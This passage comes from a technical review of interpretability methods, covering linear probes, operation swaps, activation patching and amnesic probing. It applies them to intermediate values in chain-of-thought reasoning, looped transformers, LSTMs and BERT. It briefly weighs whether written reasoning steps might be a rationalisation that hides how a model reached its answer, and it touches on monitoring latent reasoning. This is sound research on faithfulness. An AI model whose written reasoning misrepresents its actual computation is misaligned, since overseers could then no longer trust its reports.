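If the state is biased toward sums by the same amount whatever the operation, as a decaying memory is, that bias raises $D_+$ and lowers $D_-$ by the same amount, so it cancels out and only a bias that changes with the operation remains.

Real mixtures can also depend somewhat on the operation, so the right threshold for $I$ is not obvious. Merin set it using synthetic states that contain copies of the inputs and one generic mixture, but no term for the computed value. The mixture either multiplies random codes for pairs of inputs, multiplies circular features, passes the inputs through a random network, or assigns a random code to each pair. These states show how high $I$ can go without any addition or subtraction.

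### The swap that failed its own test

The original operation swap compared the accuracies of probes. Merin tested whether this method could detect a computed value by applying it to a case where such a value was almost certainly present. Qwen2.5-7B solved two-step problems by writing an intermediate result and then the answer, and it wrote the intermediate result correctly in 91% of 12,000 prompts. The model's state one token before that result should have contained the number it was about to write.

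The probe's score was 0.25 above the copy ceiling, but $I$ was only 0.017, below the threshold of 0.05, so the swap missed a value that the model was about to output. This happened because the probes were too accurate. They read the sum, the difference and even random functions of the two operands with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00, so one probe could hardly score higher than another. The accuracy swap could also give false positives, since on other problems synthetic states with no term for the computed value scored as high as 0.14.

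Merin's replacement measures how much of the state's variation each value explains. It first removes what the one-hot copies can predict, along with the answer where the answer would reveal the value. It then groups what remains of the states by the value of the sum, calculates the share of variance that the group averages explain in new families, and repeats this for the difference. A value that takes up more of the state gets a higher score, even when probes read both values perfectly.

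Under the new swap, a value counts as following the operation only if $D_+$ and $D_-$ are both positive, and $I$ is reliably above zero and at least 0.30 times the share explained by the value the problem needs. The highest ratio among 420 synthetic states was 0.19, which Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up to get the 0.30 threshold.

Merin fixed these rules before testing them on new controls. The swap detected the answer in Qwen2.5-7B just before the model wrote it, with a ratio of 0.65, and the intermediate result in Mistral-7B, with a ratio of 0.48. None of another 420 synthetic states passed. After seeing the other results, Merin substituted the Mistral test for one on a smaller Qwen model, but did not change the statistic. The smaller model had not solved enough problems to qualify.

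Three tokens before either model wrote the intermediate result, the new swap was inconclusive, and the state favoured the difference whether the problem was addition or subtraction. Because of these weaknesses, an inconclusive result some distance from the output is not evidence that the value is absent.

The swap also does not test whether the model uses the value. In small transformers trained from scratch to compute an unwritten sum or difference, the swap detected the value at every position tested, including filler tokens where the value had no effect on the answer. An independent probe confirmed that the value was readable there. In networks whose task did not require the value, the swap never detected it. However, one of 270 synthetic states built for that task passed the swap test, so false positives are rare but possible. A real network may also mix its inputs in ways that none of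 the synthetic states do.

### When do language models work out intermediate answers?

These tests are relevant to a dispute about chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. If a model finds the answer before it starts writing, the steps may be a rationalisation rather than a record of how it got there. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues used linear probes to find out when the answers appear in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), an earlier version of which was titled *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024).

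The main problems take the form "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model cannot work out A when it first reads A's equation, because B's value comes later. It writes a chain that repeats B's equation, gives B = 5, repeats A's equation with 5 filled in, and ends with A = 6. The letters, numbers and operators vary, but every value is a single digit. With three worked examples in the prompt, the models solve almost all of these problems.

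Kudo and colleagues fitted a separate linear classifier for each token position, layer and variable. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, with no equation in both sets. They counted a value as derived at the first position where the best layer's probe exceeded 90% accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the highest accuracies before and during the chain were:

| Problem | Value | Operations needed | Before the chain | During the chain |
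|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Before the chain, only the value stated outright in the prompt passed the threshold. The pattern was similar in all nine models they tested on the two-step problems, where accuracy for B before the chain ranged from 28.9% to 67.4%. They concluded that the models work out each value while writing the chain.

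Activation patching in Qwen2.5-7B supported this conclusion. Replacing the states at B's equation in the chain with those from another problem changed the value of B that the model wrote next. Replacing the states at the same equation in the original question had almost no effect. The final answer also depended mostly on the last steps of the chain.

The probe results alone don't show whether the model computes B before it starts to write. An accuracy of 50% is far above guessing, which could mean that the model has often computed B by then, but a probe can reach such a score partly from copies of the input digits. For example, because B has to be a single digit, an equation that starts "B = 8 +" leaves only 8 and 9 as possible values.

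One of Kudo and colleagues' results also points toward copies or mixtures. Some problems included a third equation that did not affect the answer, and the examples showed that the equation in that position was irrelevant. Before the chain, the probe read the irrelevant value with 43.7% accuracy, almost as well as the relevant B in the same problems, at 47.7%. During the chain, accuracy rose to 100% for B but never exceeded 23.7% for the irrelevant value. If the early scores came from purposeful calculation, we would expect a larger gap before the chain as well.

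The 90% threshold can miss a value that is present. Merin applied the same kind of probe to the first digit in B's equation, which appears in the prompt. The probe had an accuracy of 0.59 at the end of the prompt, although comparing prompts that differed only in that digit identified it perfectly.

### Testing for an early intermediate answer

Merin repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-7B with the two-step problems. The standard probe again read B before the chain, this time with 0.64 accuracy. The state also combined the operands beyond the copy ceiling, by 0.38 at the end of B's equation and by 0.14 at the end of the prompt. But the operation swap was inconclusive at both positions, with the same constant preference for the difference as in the controls. The results therefore show that the state mixed the two digits, but not that it held B.

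An intervention that ignores copied digits can make the model seem to use a separate encoding of B when it is using the digit itself. In a shorter format, the model writes only "B = 5, A = 6", without first repeating B's equation. Merin replaced the part of the state that encodes B at the end of its equation with the same part from another problem, and the model then wrote the other problem's value for B in 30% of pairs. That fell to 2% when Merin removed the directions that encode the copied digit from the replacement. Replacing only the copied digit changed the value in 96% of pairs. The model was using the digit at that token, and the directions for B overlapped with those for the digit.

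In the full-chain format, replacing the whole state at either position, from layer 12 onwards, never changed the B that the model wrote. This check covered only 40 pairs, but it agrees with Kudo and colleagues' patching results. The chain repeats the equation, and the model calculates B from that copy.

Answering directly is harder, because the model has to get from the digits to A without writing anything in between. Kudo and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B answer directly. Merin reports that it still got 77.8% of the problems right and that their probe read B with 69.1% accuracy before the answer. When Merin repeated the experiment, 69% of the answers were right, and the probe's accuracy was 74% just before the answer and up to 58% at the end of the prompt.

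Removing the copies was not enough here because, within a family of prompts, the answer determines B, so B's directions also overlap with the answer's. After Merin removed both overlaps, only 35–54% of B's directions were left. In small networks that certainly used an intermediate value, a similar intervention often failed to detect that value when so little remained. The near-zero effects Merin found this way are therefore weak evidence.

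Merin then replaced whole states, which does not require finding B's directions at all. The main test used pairs of problems with the same answer but different values of B. For example:

- A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2, so B is 5 and A is 6
- A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1, so B is 4 and A is 6

If the model carries B forward as a separate value, moving the later states from the second problem into the first should change B to 4 and leave the 1 unchanged. The model should then answer 5, which is not the answer to either problem. Merin replaced the states after every layer at all five tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer. For comparison, Merin also replaced the states at the digit that differed between the two versions of B's equation.

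A second experiment used pairs with different answers and the same number added to or subtracted from B. There, a carried B, a carried answer or carried copies of the digits would all produce the other problem's answer. The table gives the share of 1,000 pairs in which the predicted answer appeared, first for pairs that differed in the first digit of B's equation and then for pairs that differed in the second:

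| States replaced | Equal answers | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| The digit that differs | 90%, 88% | 99.8%, 99.9% |
| All five tokens after B's equation | 0.3%, 0.2% | 8.1%, 8.3% |
| Only the "=" among those five | not tested | 5.8%, 5.4% |
| The other four | not tested | 1.1%, 2.0% |

The model therefore did not carry B alone past its equation. It seems to go back to the digits themselves. Replacing a digit's states after layer 22 of 28 still changed the answer in 40% or 70% of the equal-answer pairs, depending on the digit, but replacing them after layer 23 had almost no effect. A probe could read B with moderate accuracy at the end of the prompt, but replacing the whole state there changed practically nothing, so the B it read had no detectable role in the answer.

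This supports Kudo and colleagues' conclusion about intermediate answers, but the 8% with different answers allows for a weak exception. Equal-answer pairs cannot show whether the model carries a finished answer forward, because both problems have the same answer. Most of the 8% came from the "=" in the line the model has to complete, and the effect appeared only from about layer 20. Whether that counts as deriving the answer early depends on whether the "=" belongs to the question or to the response. The state at that token may also hold copies of the digits instead of an answer. Merin located the effect there only after seeing the main result, so this finding needs a separate test.

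It is also unclear whether the model ever forms B when it answers directly. It could calculate B and A in quick succession in the late layers, or go straight from the three digits to a memorised answer, and the patching results fit both. For answers with a chain, the tests could not rule out that the model holds B before it starts writing and then doesn't use it. The re-test covers one of the nine models and one type of problem, and the whole-state replacements used only small numbers and problems that the model answered correctly. A model is less likely to have memorised the answers to longer calculations, so it might have to carry an intermediate value in those even if it does not need to here.

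## Do looped models hold intermediate values in their recurring state?

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers to work out an answer before it writes anything. A looped transformer can repeat its block more times for a harder problem, so each loop might carry out one step of a calculation, like a line in a written chain of thought. The intermediate results would then exist only in the hidden state, which gives researchers a new reason to probe recurrent networks.

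Accuracy alone can't show whether looped models hold intermediate values in their recurring state. When Merin had Ouro-1.4B answer GSM8K problems without writing any steps, the model got 6.5% right after one loop, 20% after two and 23% after four. Most of the gain came from the second loop, which also improves Ouro's scores on benchmarks that involve no arithmetic, so the extra loop may simply make it a better language model.

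### Decoding Huginn through its own output layers

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a hidden chain of thought in Huginn. This model has two opening layers, a repeated block of four layers, and two closing layers. The opening layers process the prompt once and pass the result to every loop, and the closing layers prepare the output. With 16 loops, the computation runs through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers, and Lu and colleagues decoded the state after each one.

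They used the model's own output matrix, rather than a trained probe, to rank every token in its vocabulary. They applied the matrix to the state either directly (the logit lens) or after running the state through the two closing layers (which they call the coda lens). Neither method learns from labelled examples, so a good rank for the right number can't come from a probe that has learned to add. But both methods find a value only if the output layers would turn it into a token, while a trained linear probe can also find a value along directions that those layers ignore.

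The two lenses gave conflicting results on the same states. After the block's fourth layer, the logit lens returned tokens such as "friendships" and "impulse" for an arithmetic problem, while the coda lens returned 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first layer, the logit lens returned mostly digits, while the coda lens returned words such as "answer" and "clarification". In normal use, the closing layers receive only the fourth layer's output, which is probably why the coda lens works only on that layer's output.

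For the main test, Lu and colleagues used problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If Huginn worked in steps, the 6 should rise in the ranking first and the 7 some loops later. They chose 67 problems that Huginn solved and in which the intermediate result and the answer were both single digits. Both numbers rose quickly in the first few loops, and the answer generally ranked above the intermediate result. In most problems the order reversed at around the sixth loop. Lu and colleagues left this reversal for later work to explain.

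Even if the 6 had risen early, the rise would have been hard to interpret because the comparison token was "the". All ten digits should rise relative to "the" once the state indicates that a number comes next. A digit with no role in the problem would have been a better baseline.

Huginn may also have done little hidden reasoning for probes to find. It solved only 19% of these short problems. On GSM8K, its accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. When it wrote out its reasoning, it scored 25% or 38%, depending on how strictly Lu and colleagues marked the answers.

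Huginn's predictions do at least change from loop to loop, more than those of other looped models. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) compared eight looped models, decoding the state only at the end of each loop, where it can normally pass to the model's output layers. In four Ouro models and two others, the top prediction for 76–89% of answer tokens was already final after the first loop. In Huginn, this was true of only 33%, and the share reached 90% after 8 to 11 of the 16 loops.

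When a model decides on its output in an early loop, it has fewer loops for a chain that takes one step per loop. It could still take several steps within a loop, since one loop of Ouro has 24 or 48 layers. Many tokens in a generated answer need no calculation, so an average over all tokens is weak evidence about the few that do.

### An unwritten sum in Ouro

Merin tested Ouro-1.4B with trained probes on problems of the form $a + b - c$. In one problem, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, so the model has to write 47 but never the intermediate 60. The probes were applied to the state at the answer's first digit, just before Ouro wrote the second. In two sets of 7,200 problems, their accuracy in reading $a + b$ was about 0.2 above the copy ceiling, the highest accuracy a probe could reach from copies of the inputs alone. At the end of the prompt, their accuracy did not exceed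 the ceiling.

All of those problems required the sum, so a general bias toward sums could explain the result. Merin therefore ran the operation swap on new problems, in which a friend either gave Maya stickers or took some of hers. After removing what copies of the three numbers and the answer's digit could explain, Merin measured how much of the remaining variance each value accounted for:

| | Explained by $a + b$ | Explained by $a - b$ |
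|---|---|---|
| Problems that need $a + b$ | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Problems that need $a - b$ | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The value the problem needs explains more in both rows, so the state depends on the operation. The effect passed Merin's threshold but is small. Random functions of the operands explain about 0.1%, while a value a language model is about to write explained 11–15% in the control experiments. When Merin also removed the carry and borrow, the sum's lead in the first row fell from 0.2 to 0.1 percentage points, though the swap still gave a positive result.

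A probe cannot show that Ouro formed the sum before the answer, because

$$a + b = (a + b - c) + c$$

If the state holds the 7 that Ouro is about to write and a copy of the 3 from 13, and the network mixes the two, a probe can read the 0 at the end of 60 even if the network never calculated 60. The order in which the values become readable does not suggest that the network calculates the sum before the answer either. The sum and the answer were about equally readable after the first loop, and the answer was more readable after the second.

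It is also unclear whether Ouro uses the sum. At the end of each of the first three loops, Merin replaced the part of the state that encodes $a + b$ with the same part from another problem. The written digit changed to match in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the directions that encode the answer. The directions for $a - b$, which these problems do not need, changed the digit more often than those for $a + b$, so the 4% may not reflect any use of the sum.

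Merin had to repeat the replacement because Ouro undoes a single early one. When Merin replaced the answer's directions only after the first loop, the replacement succeeded in 0.9% of pairs. The states at the other tokens still held the original numbers, so attention could presumably restore what Merin had overwritten.

### Small models trained to take many steps

Intermediate values appear much more clearly in looped models trained from scratch on tasks with many steps. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers a 16-node cycle as a shuffled list of links. The model had to follow a given number of links from a given node and output the node it reached. They fitted linear probes for every node along the way and scored them by their accuracy minus that of the same probes on shuffled labels.

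In a model with four layers and eight loops, the nodes became readable in the order of the walk, roughly one per loop. A model with eight layers and only four loops fit several steps into each loop. An ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers could also learn the task when trained at a lower learning rate. But on walks of four links, no node after the start was readable in its first 25 layers, and then all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30.

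Sesodia and colleagues suggest several reasons why Lu and colleagues saw so little in Huginn. One is the decoding method, since in the small models the logit lens recovered every step in only one training run for each number of loops, while trained probes recovered every step of a four-link walk in most runs. Another is training, because Huginn trains with a varying number of loops and learns only from the last eight. The task may also matter. The small models practised walks of every length, so a node that was an intermediate step in one problem was the answer to another, and ordinary text rarely provides this kind of practice.

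Their test of whether the models use these nodes gave mixed results. They copied the state just before the answer from a problem with the same cycle but a different start. The model then gave the other problem's answer, and in two of three runs it always did so when the state was copied after the second loop or later. But a copied start node could have the same effect as a copied intermediate node, at least in the early loops. A sharper version copied the state from a problem with the same start but a different cycle. If the state holds the current node, the model should continue from that node along the links in its own prompt, but it did so in only one of five runs.

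Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) report stronger evidence from a similar task in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* Their model had memorised which entity each relation leads to, so the prompt contained only a starting entity and a series of relations. Linear probes could read the intermediate entities in order. In chains of ten relations, the researchers swapped in a new entity by replacing only the part of the state that the probe used to identify the current one, at a single token and in one of loops 2 to 5. The model then gave the answer that the new entity leads to in 79–97% of cases. Replacing the same number of random directions produced that answer 67 to 82 percentage points less often.

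They also took replacement states from chains that had reached the same entity by another route, and the model still gave the original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. The probed directions therefore encoded the entity but not the route to it. No comparable result exists for the sum in Ouro.

The loop at which a value becomes readable depends on how the model was trained. In a separate experiment on single facts, such as a person's employer, Massoli and colleagues compared models that received feedback on only the last loop's output with models that received it on every loop's output. Models with feedback on only the last loop needed 2 to 7 loops to make the facts nearly as readable as they would become. With feedback on every loop and a separate normalisation step for each loop's output, one loop was enough in all eight designs. Ouro was also trained on every loop's output, so its early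 decisions may reflect its training objective more than any general property of looping.

### Correct answers without the expected steps

Even a model trained on a step-by-step task can solve it without the intermediate steps becoming readable. In one 16-loop run that Sesodia and colleagues examined, the model reached the end of an eight-link walk although six of the intermediate nodes never became readable. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied when this happens, using two kinds of looped model that received feedback only on final answers.

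The first kind, MR-Loop, adds the prompt to its state again on every loop and matches the number of loops to the length of the input. The second, DR-Loop, takes in the prompt once and trains with a number of loops that does not depend on the prompt's length. On chains of relations, the correct intermediate entities could be read from the states of both. MR-Loop kept the current entity at the equals sign and updated it on each loop. The logit lens identified it every time, even in 15-token inputs, though the training inputs had at most 12 tokens. DR-Loop left each entity at the token of the relation that produced it.

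The two kinds differed more on arithmetic. Here the model starts from a number $s$ and updates it with each new multiplier $x$:

$$s \rightarrow (sx + 1) \bmod m$$

For several non-prime values of $m$, DR-Loop answered correctly on inputs longer than those in training, but many of the intermediate numbers could be recovered only weakly or not at all. MR-Loop showed a much more complete series of numbers for $m = 11$. For $m = 50$, it also answered correctly, but the correct numbers became clear mainly in the last few updates. Whether a model's intermediate steps can be recovered therefore depends on the task as well as the model's design.

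Liang and colleagues explain this by how much of each number the rest of the calculation needs. Suppose that $m = 50$ and the next multiplier is 10. Starting from 3 gives 31, but so does starting from 8, because 81 leaves a remainder of 31. Only the remainder of $s$ after division by 5 matters. If the multiplier after that is 5, even this becomes irrelevant:

$$5(10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6$$

The result is 6 whatever $s$ was, so a model can ignore everything that came before. With a prime modulus such as 11, multiplying by anything other than a multiple of 11 keeps different numbers different, so the model can't use this shortcut.

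A probe for the full value of $s$ could fail on such a model even if the model had done every calculation it needed. The remainder after division by 5 might be a better target. Liang and colleagues also relied on the logit lens, so some of the missing numbers may have been present in a form that a trained probe could read.

They also found the opposite mismatch, in which a value stays readable but stops being usable. They copied the state for one entity in DR-Loop to a later point in a chain of relations. When the model had only just computed the entity, it applied the next relation and gave the right result a score of 0.65. When the copied state had first gone through further loops, the score was 0.04, although the logit lens still identified the entity 97% of the time. Adding one fixed direction to the older state raised the score to 0.70. The same direction worked at other points in the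 chain, so the state seems to encode whether an entity is ready for use separately from which entity it is.

### Readable features in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 27-million-parameter network that solves grid puzzles, has two recurring states. It updates the low-level state several times for each update of the high-level one. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, fitted probes to both states. Probes on either state predicted whether a Sudoku cell broke the rule for its row with about 88% accuracy, and whether the model's path through a maze was valid with 92–96% accuracy. For such yes-or-no questions, the majority-class baseline may also be high.

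Rodrigues and Kang then removed the direction $w$ that a probe had found, scaled to length 1, from the state $z$:

$$z \rightarrow z - (z \cdot w)\,w$$

This changed the model's solutions very little, and no more than removing random directions did. Setting the whole high-level state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19 percentage points.

In mazes, probe scores also failed to show which state mattered for producing a valid path. Probes predicted whether the path was valid about equally well from the low-level and high-level states. But when Rodrigues and Kang replaced the low-level state with one from another maze, at any step from the fourth onward, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step.

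Removing a single direction is a fairly weak test, since other directions may carry the same information and later updates may restore it, as they did in Ouro. Massoli and colleagues replaced a whole set of directions and supplied a specific alternative that the model could use. The targets also differ, since a model needs the current entity to follow the next relation but may not need a summary of whether a row contains a mistake.

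Rodrigues and Kang looked for more influential features by training sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, but removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. They suspected that the cause might be the model's unusual training, which adjusts the weights using only the final update of each state. In a new comparison on Sudoku, removing 50 features lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points after this training and by about 30 points after training through all the updates. The most active features were no more important than random ones in either version.

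## Does the network use the value that the probe reads?

Researchers fit a probe to saved hidden states without looking at what the network does with those states next. Take the two-unit memory from earlier, with $h_1 = b + 0.5a$ and $h_2 = b + 0.2a$. Either of these output layers could sit on top of it:

$$y = \tfrac{8}{3}h_1 - \tfrac{5}{3}h_2 = a + b, \qquad y = -\tfrac{2}{3}h_1 + \tfrac{5}{3}h_2 = b$$

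The two networks have identical hidden states, so a linear probe reads $a$ perfectly in both, but only the network that outputs the sum depends on $a$. Comparisons with untrained networks, control tasks and copy ceilings cannot distinguish the two, because they test only the hidden states, not how each network computes its output from them. To find out whether a network uses $a$, we have to change the value of $a$ in the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

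### Changing a value inside the state

After the inputs 3 and 5, the units hold 6.5 and 5.6. Raising $a$ by 1 raises $h_1$ by 0.5 and $h_2$ by 0.2, so adding (0.5, 0.2) to the state produces the state that the inputs 4 and 5 would give. The first output then rises from 8 to 9, and the second stays at 5.

Researchers rarely know how a value enters the state of a real network, and pushing the state along a probe's weights can change other values too. The weights for $a$ are 10/3 and −10/3. Adding (0.15, −0.15) to the state raises the probe's reading of $a$ from 3 to 4, but it also lowers $b$ from 5 to 4.65. The output of the network that ignores $a$ therefore changes, which could be mistaken for evidence that the network uses $a$. A probe's weights have to cancel the other operand, so they need not point in the direction that the value itself moves the state. The difference between the average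 states for two values of $a$ is a better choice. If the operands are independent, it points exactly along (0.5, 0.2).

Another approach is to remove the information that the probe reads and measure how much performance drops. Activation patching is a more specific test because it replaces the value with a chosen alternative, which should produce a particular new answer if the network uses the value. Patching the whole state requires no probe, but it also changes everything else encoded at that position.

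### Correcting an LSTM's memory of the subject

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used probes to find and repair a fault in an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. An English verb must agree with its subject in number, even when another noun comes between them, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", so the model has to keep the subject's number in its state until it reaches the verb. An answer was correct if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

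Giulianelli and colleagues trained diagnostic classifiers to predict singular or plural from the states at each word. In the second layer's hidden state, the classifiers' accuracy averaged 90% for sentences where the model chose the right verb and 62% for those where it chose the wrong one.

They then trained a separate classifier for each position, using sentences with a noun of the opposite number three words after the subject. In the sentences the model got wrong, the number was already harder to read at the subject. After the intervening noun, accuracy fell below chance, which suggests that the state held the number of the wrong noun. The form of the information also changed over time. A classifier trained at the subject worked poorly on later words, while classifiers trained on the words between the subject and the verb worked well on one another's states. A probe fitted at one step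 can therefore fail at another even though the network still holds the value.

Because the trouble began at the subject, Giulianelli and colleagues intervened there. They paused the LSTM right after the subject and moved the hidden state and memory cell of both layers slightly toward the correct label. For a logistic probe with weights $w$, this step is

$$h \rightarrow h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the probe assigns to plural, $y$ is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and $\eta$, set to 0.5, controls the step size. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

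Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The test set contains 41 natural sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the gains amount to 3 and 18 sentences, and most of the evidence comes from the nonsense sentences. In "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the correction, "suggests" was clearly more probable, while the probabilities of the earlier words hardly changed. The correction also lasted, since the classifiers identified the grammatical number more accurately at later words.

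Improved accuracy is better evidence of use than reduced accuracy would be, because few arbitrary changes make a model more accurate. The evidence would have been stronger if a matching push toward the wrong number had lowered accuracy by a similar amount. The method also needs the correct label, so it can test what the LSTM uses but can't correct the LSTM's errors on new text.

### Properties that the task does not need

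Networks also retain information that is irrelevant to their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so distinguishing past from present could not help with the task. For comparison, the researchers trained the same architectures on the same number of sentence pairs with mixed tenses.

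They then probed for the tense of new sentences, where guessing gives 50%. For an LSTM that reads in both directions and averages its states, the probe scored 82.8% after training on only past-tense data and 82.9% after training on mixed tenses. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

Much of this readability came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In networks trained on the full dataset, replacing these with random vectors lowered the score for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random starting vectors, past-only and mixed training led to nearly the same score (63.1% and 63.8%).

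Ravichander and colleagues trained LSTMs to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted a c at a random position after the first letter. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe detected it in the LSTM's state with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about the c and did the task equally well. This fits the results for untrained LSTMs, which also keep traces of their input. Training puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to erase an operand it no longer needs, so the operand can remain readable by a probe.

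### Removing what a probe can read

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by making it unreadable to linear classifiers, then measuring how well BERT could still predict words. The removal procedure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), fits a linear classifier for the property to BERT's states, removes the directions it relies on, and fits a new classifier to what is left. This was repeated until no classifier beat the majority class by more than one percentage point.

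They added two controls. Removing equally many random directions measures the damage from shrinking the state. Giving the true labels back to the model and retraining its output layer tests whether the loss of the property can account for the damage. The table gives accuracies in percent for four of the six properties:

| Property | Probe (majority class) | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
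|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could read where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. BERT may still use the information, since the researchers removed it after the last layer, and earlier layers may already have used it. BERT could also see the word it had to predict in this test. When a mask hid the word, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. Across all six properties, the probe's accuracy had no detectable correlation with a property's importance, but a sample of six could reveal only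 a very strong correlation.

INLP has a more basic problem, which the two-unit memory illustrates. Removing the direction of the probe for $a$ replaces both units with their average, $b + 0.35a$. A new probe can still read $a$ from this with an R² of 0.11. Removing its direction as well leaves nothing of the state, so $b$ is lost along with $a$. Suppose we instead remove (0.5, 0.2), the direction along which $a$ moves the state. What remains is proportional to

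$$0.2h_1 - 0.5h_2 = -0.3b$$

One step removes $a$ completely and leaves $b$ perfectly readable.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared INLP with two methods that work more like this. Mean projection removes, for each class, the direction between its average state and the average of all the others. LEACE is a related method with a proof that it removes everything a linear classifier could use. In their rerun with BERT, word prediction started at 94.1%. The table gives the accuracy after removal, with the accuracy after removing equally many random directions in brackets:

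| Method | Grammatical relations | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For the grammatical relations, INLP needed 779 projections on states with 768 entries, while the other methods needed 41. INLP destroyed so much information that random removal did more damage in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence about the properties. With mean projection and LEACE, removing the property always did more damage than random removal.

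The random control is still lenient because 41 random directions contain, on average, about 5% of a state's variance, and the directions between class averages may well contain more. A stricter comparison matches the size of the change as well as the number of directions. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares an intervention's effect with that of any perturbation of the same size at the same place.

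### A readable quotient that the output ignores

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested probes on a calculation with explicit intermediate steps. They trained transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

$D$ is the digit's position, counted from 0 at the right, and the brackets mean rounding down. For example, 173 is 255 in base 8. The middle digit is at $D = 1$. Dividing 173 by 8 and rounding down gives 21, and dividing 21 by 8 leaves a remainder of 5.

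Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer models from different starting weights on numbers from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on pairs of these numbers and bases that had not occurred together in training.

The formula suggests that a model might work out $B^D$, then the quotient $N/B^D$, then the answer. In the test prompts, $D$ comes after $N$ and $B$, so the state at $D$'s position can draw on all three. Linear regressions on held-out problems supported this sequence. The last column of the table gives the largest share of the gap between the untrained network's R² and 1 that training closed:

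| Quantity | Where the probe did best | R² | R² from raw $N$, $B$ and $D$ | Gap closed by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | Position of $D$, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98% |
| $N/B^D$, rounded or not | Position of $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Answer | Output, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 89% |

The model seems to improve the probe's R² for the quotient a good deal over the raw inputs, but much less over the untrained networks. If the R² after training were 0.95, for instance, closing 33% of the gap to a perfect score would mean that the untrained network had already reached about 0.93.

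The probe may read the quotient so well because a high R² does not require division. When $D$ is 0, the quotient is $N$, and otherwise it is usually far smaller. In base 16, a rule that gives $N$ when $D$ is 0 and a fixed constant otherwise has an R² above 0.99. A linear regression on the raw inputs cannot follow this rule because it cannot make the weight on $N$ depend on $D$. A network with random weights mixes $N$ and $D$ nonlinearly, which may be enough for a linear probe to recover the rule.

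To test whether the network uses the value, Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to $D$'s position. Blocking it in all ten layers lowered accuracy to 32%. Blocking it in layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91%, but blocking it in layers 1 to 9 lowered accuracy to 35%. Attention in layer 1 reads the state that layer 0 produced, so the output depends most on an early state at $D$'s position, before the quotient is easiest to decode.

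They then patched the route from $D$'s position to the output. Attention uses two vectors from each token, a key and a value. At every layer, they replaced the key and value that the output positions received from $D$'s position with those from a donor problem. The rest of the computation, including the state at $D$'s position, still came from the original problem. The donor differed from the original only in $N$, only in $B$ or only in $D$, and always had a different answer.

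If the output reads the quotient from this position, all three kinds of donor should change the answer. Take 190 as the donor for 173, again with $B = 8$ and $D = 1$. The quotient, rounded down, would change from 21 to 23, and the answer from 5 to 7. The results were:

| Donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
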